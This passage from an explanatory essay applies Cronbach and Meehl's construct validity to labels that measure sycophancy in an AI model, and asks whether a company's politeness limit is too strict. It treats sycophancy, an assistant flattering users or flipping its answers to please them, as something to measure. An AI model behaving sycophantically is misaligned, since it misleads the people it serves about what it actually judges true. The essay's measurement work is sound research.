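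Dell and Rambachan also warn that a measure can lose its validity once people base decisions on it, much as Dietz warned about judges. If the company used the labels to train its assistant, it would have to test the comparison prompt again.

### When a prediction fails

Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the study was badly designed. Only the first counts against the labels, and the data alone may not show which explanation is right. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes the same approach for tests of models' abilities, and also allows researchers to revise either the benchmark or the nomological network when the two conflict.

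This doubt applies to the company's limit on politeness, which was the only reason for rejecting the flattery prompt. Rehani and colleagues consistently found that people rated more sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic. They measured empathy rather than politeness, and how sycophantic a chatbot seemed rather than whether it changed its answers. But if an assistant that gives in to users also tends to speak politely to them, a good measure of sycophancy should correlate with politeness, and the limit of 0.3 may be too strict.

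Researchers may not agree on a theory to test, since Batzner and colleagues note that studies of sycophancy rely on different conceptions of it. Cronbach and Meehl anticipated this problem in discussing aggression, where evidence that satisfies someone who counts repressed hostility as aggression may not satisfy someone who counts only open attacks. The company can validate its labels for its own definition of sycophancy, but a reader who defines it as flattery has no reason to accept the result.

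The company can at least check the politeness prediction without using any of the three prompts, by correlating two things it already knows: how often the assistant's answers flip on each topic and how polite the replies seem to people. If the correlation is around 0.1, the limit looks reasonable. If it's around 0.5, even a perfect measure of answer-flipping would have failed the test, and the company should drop or loosen the limit. Cronbach and Meehl would then require new data to test the revised theory, since it was changed to fit the old data.
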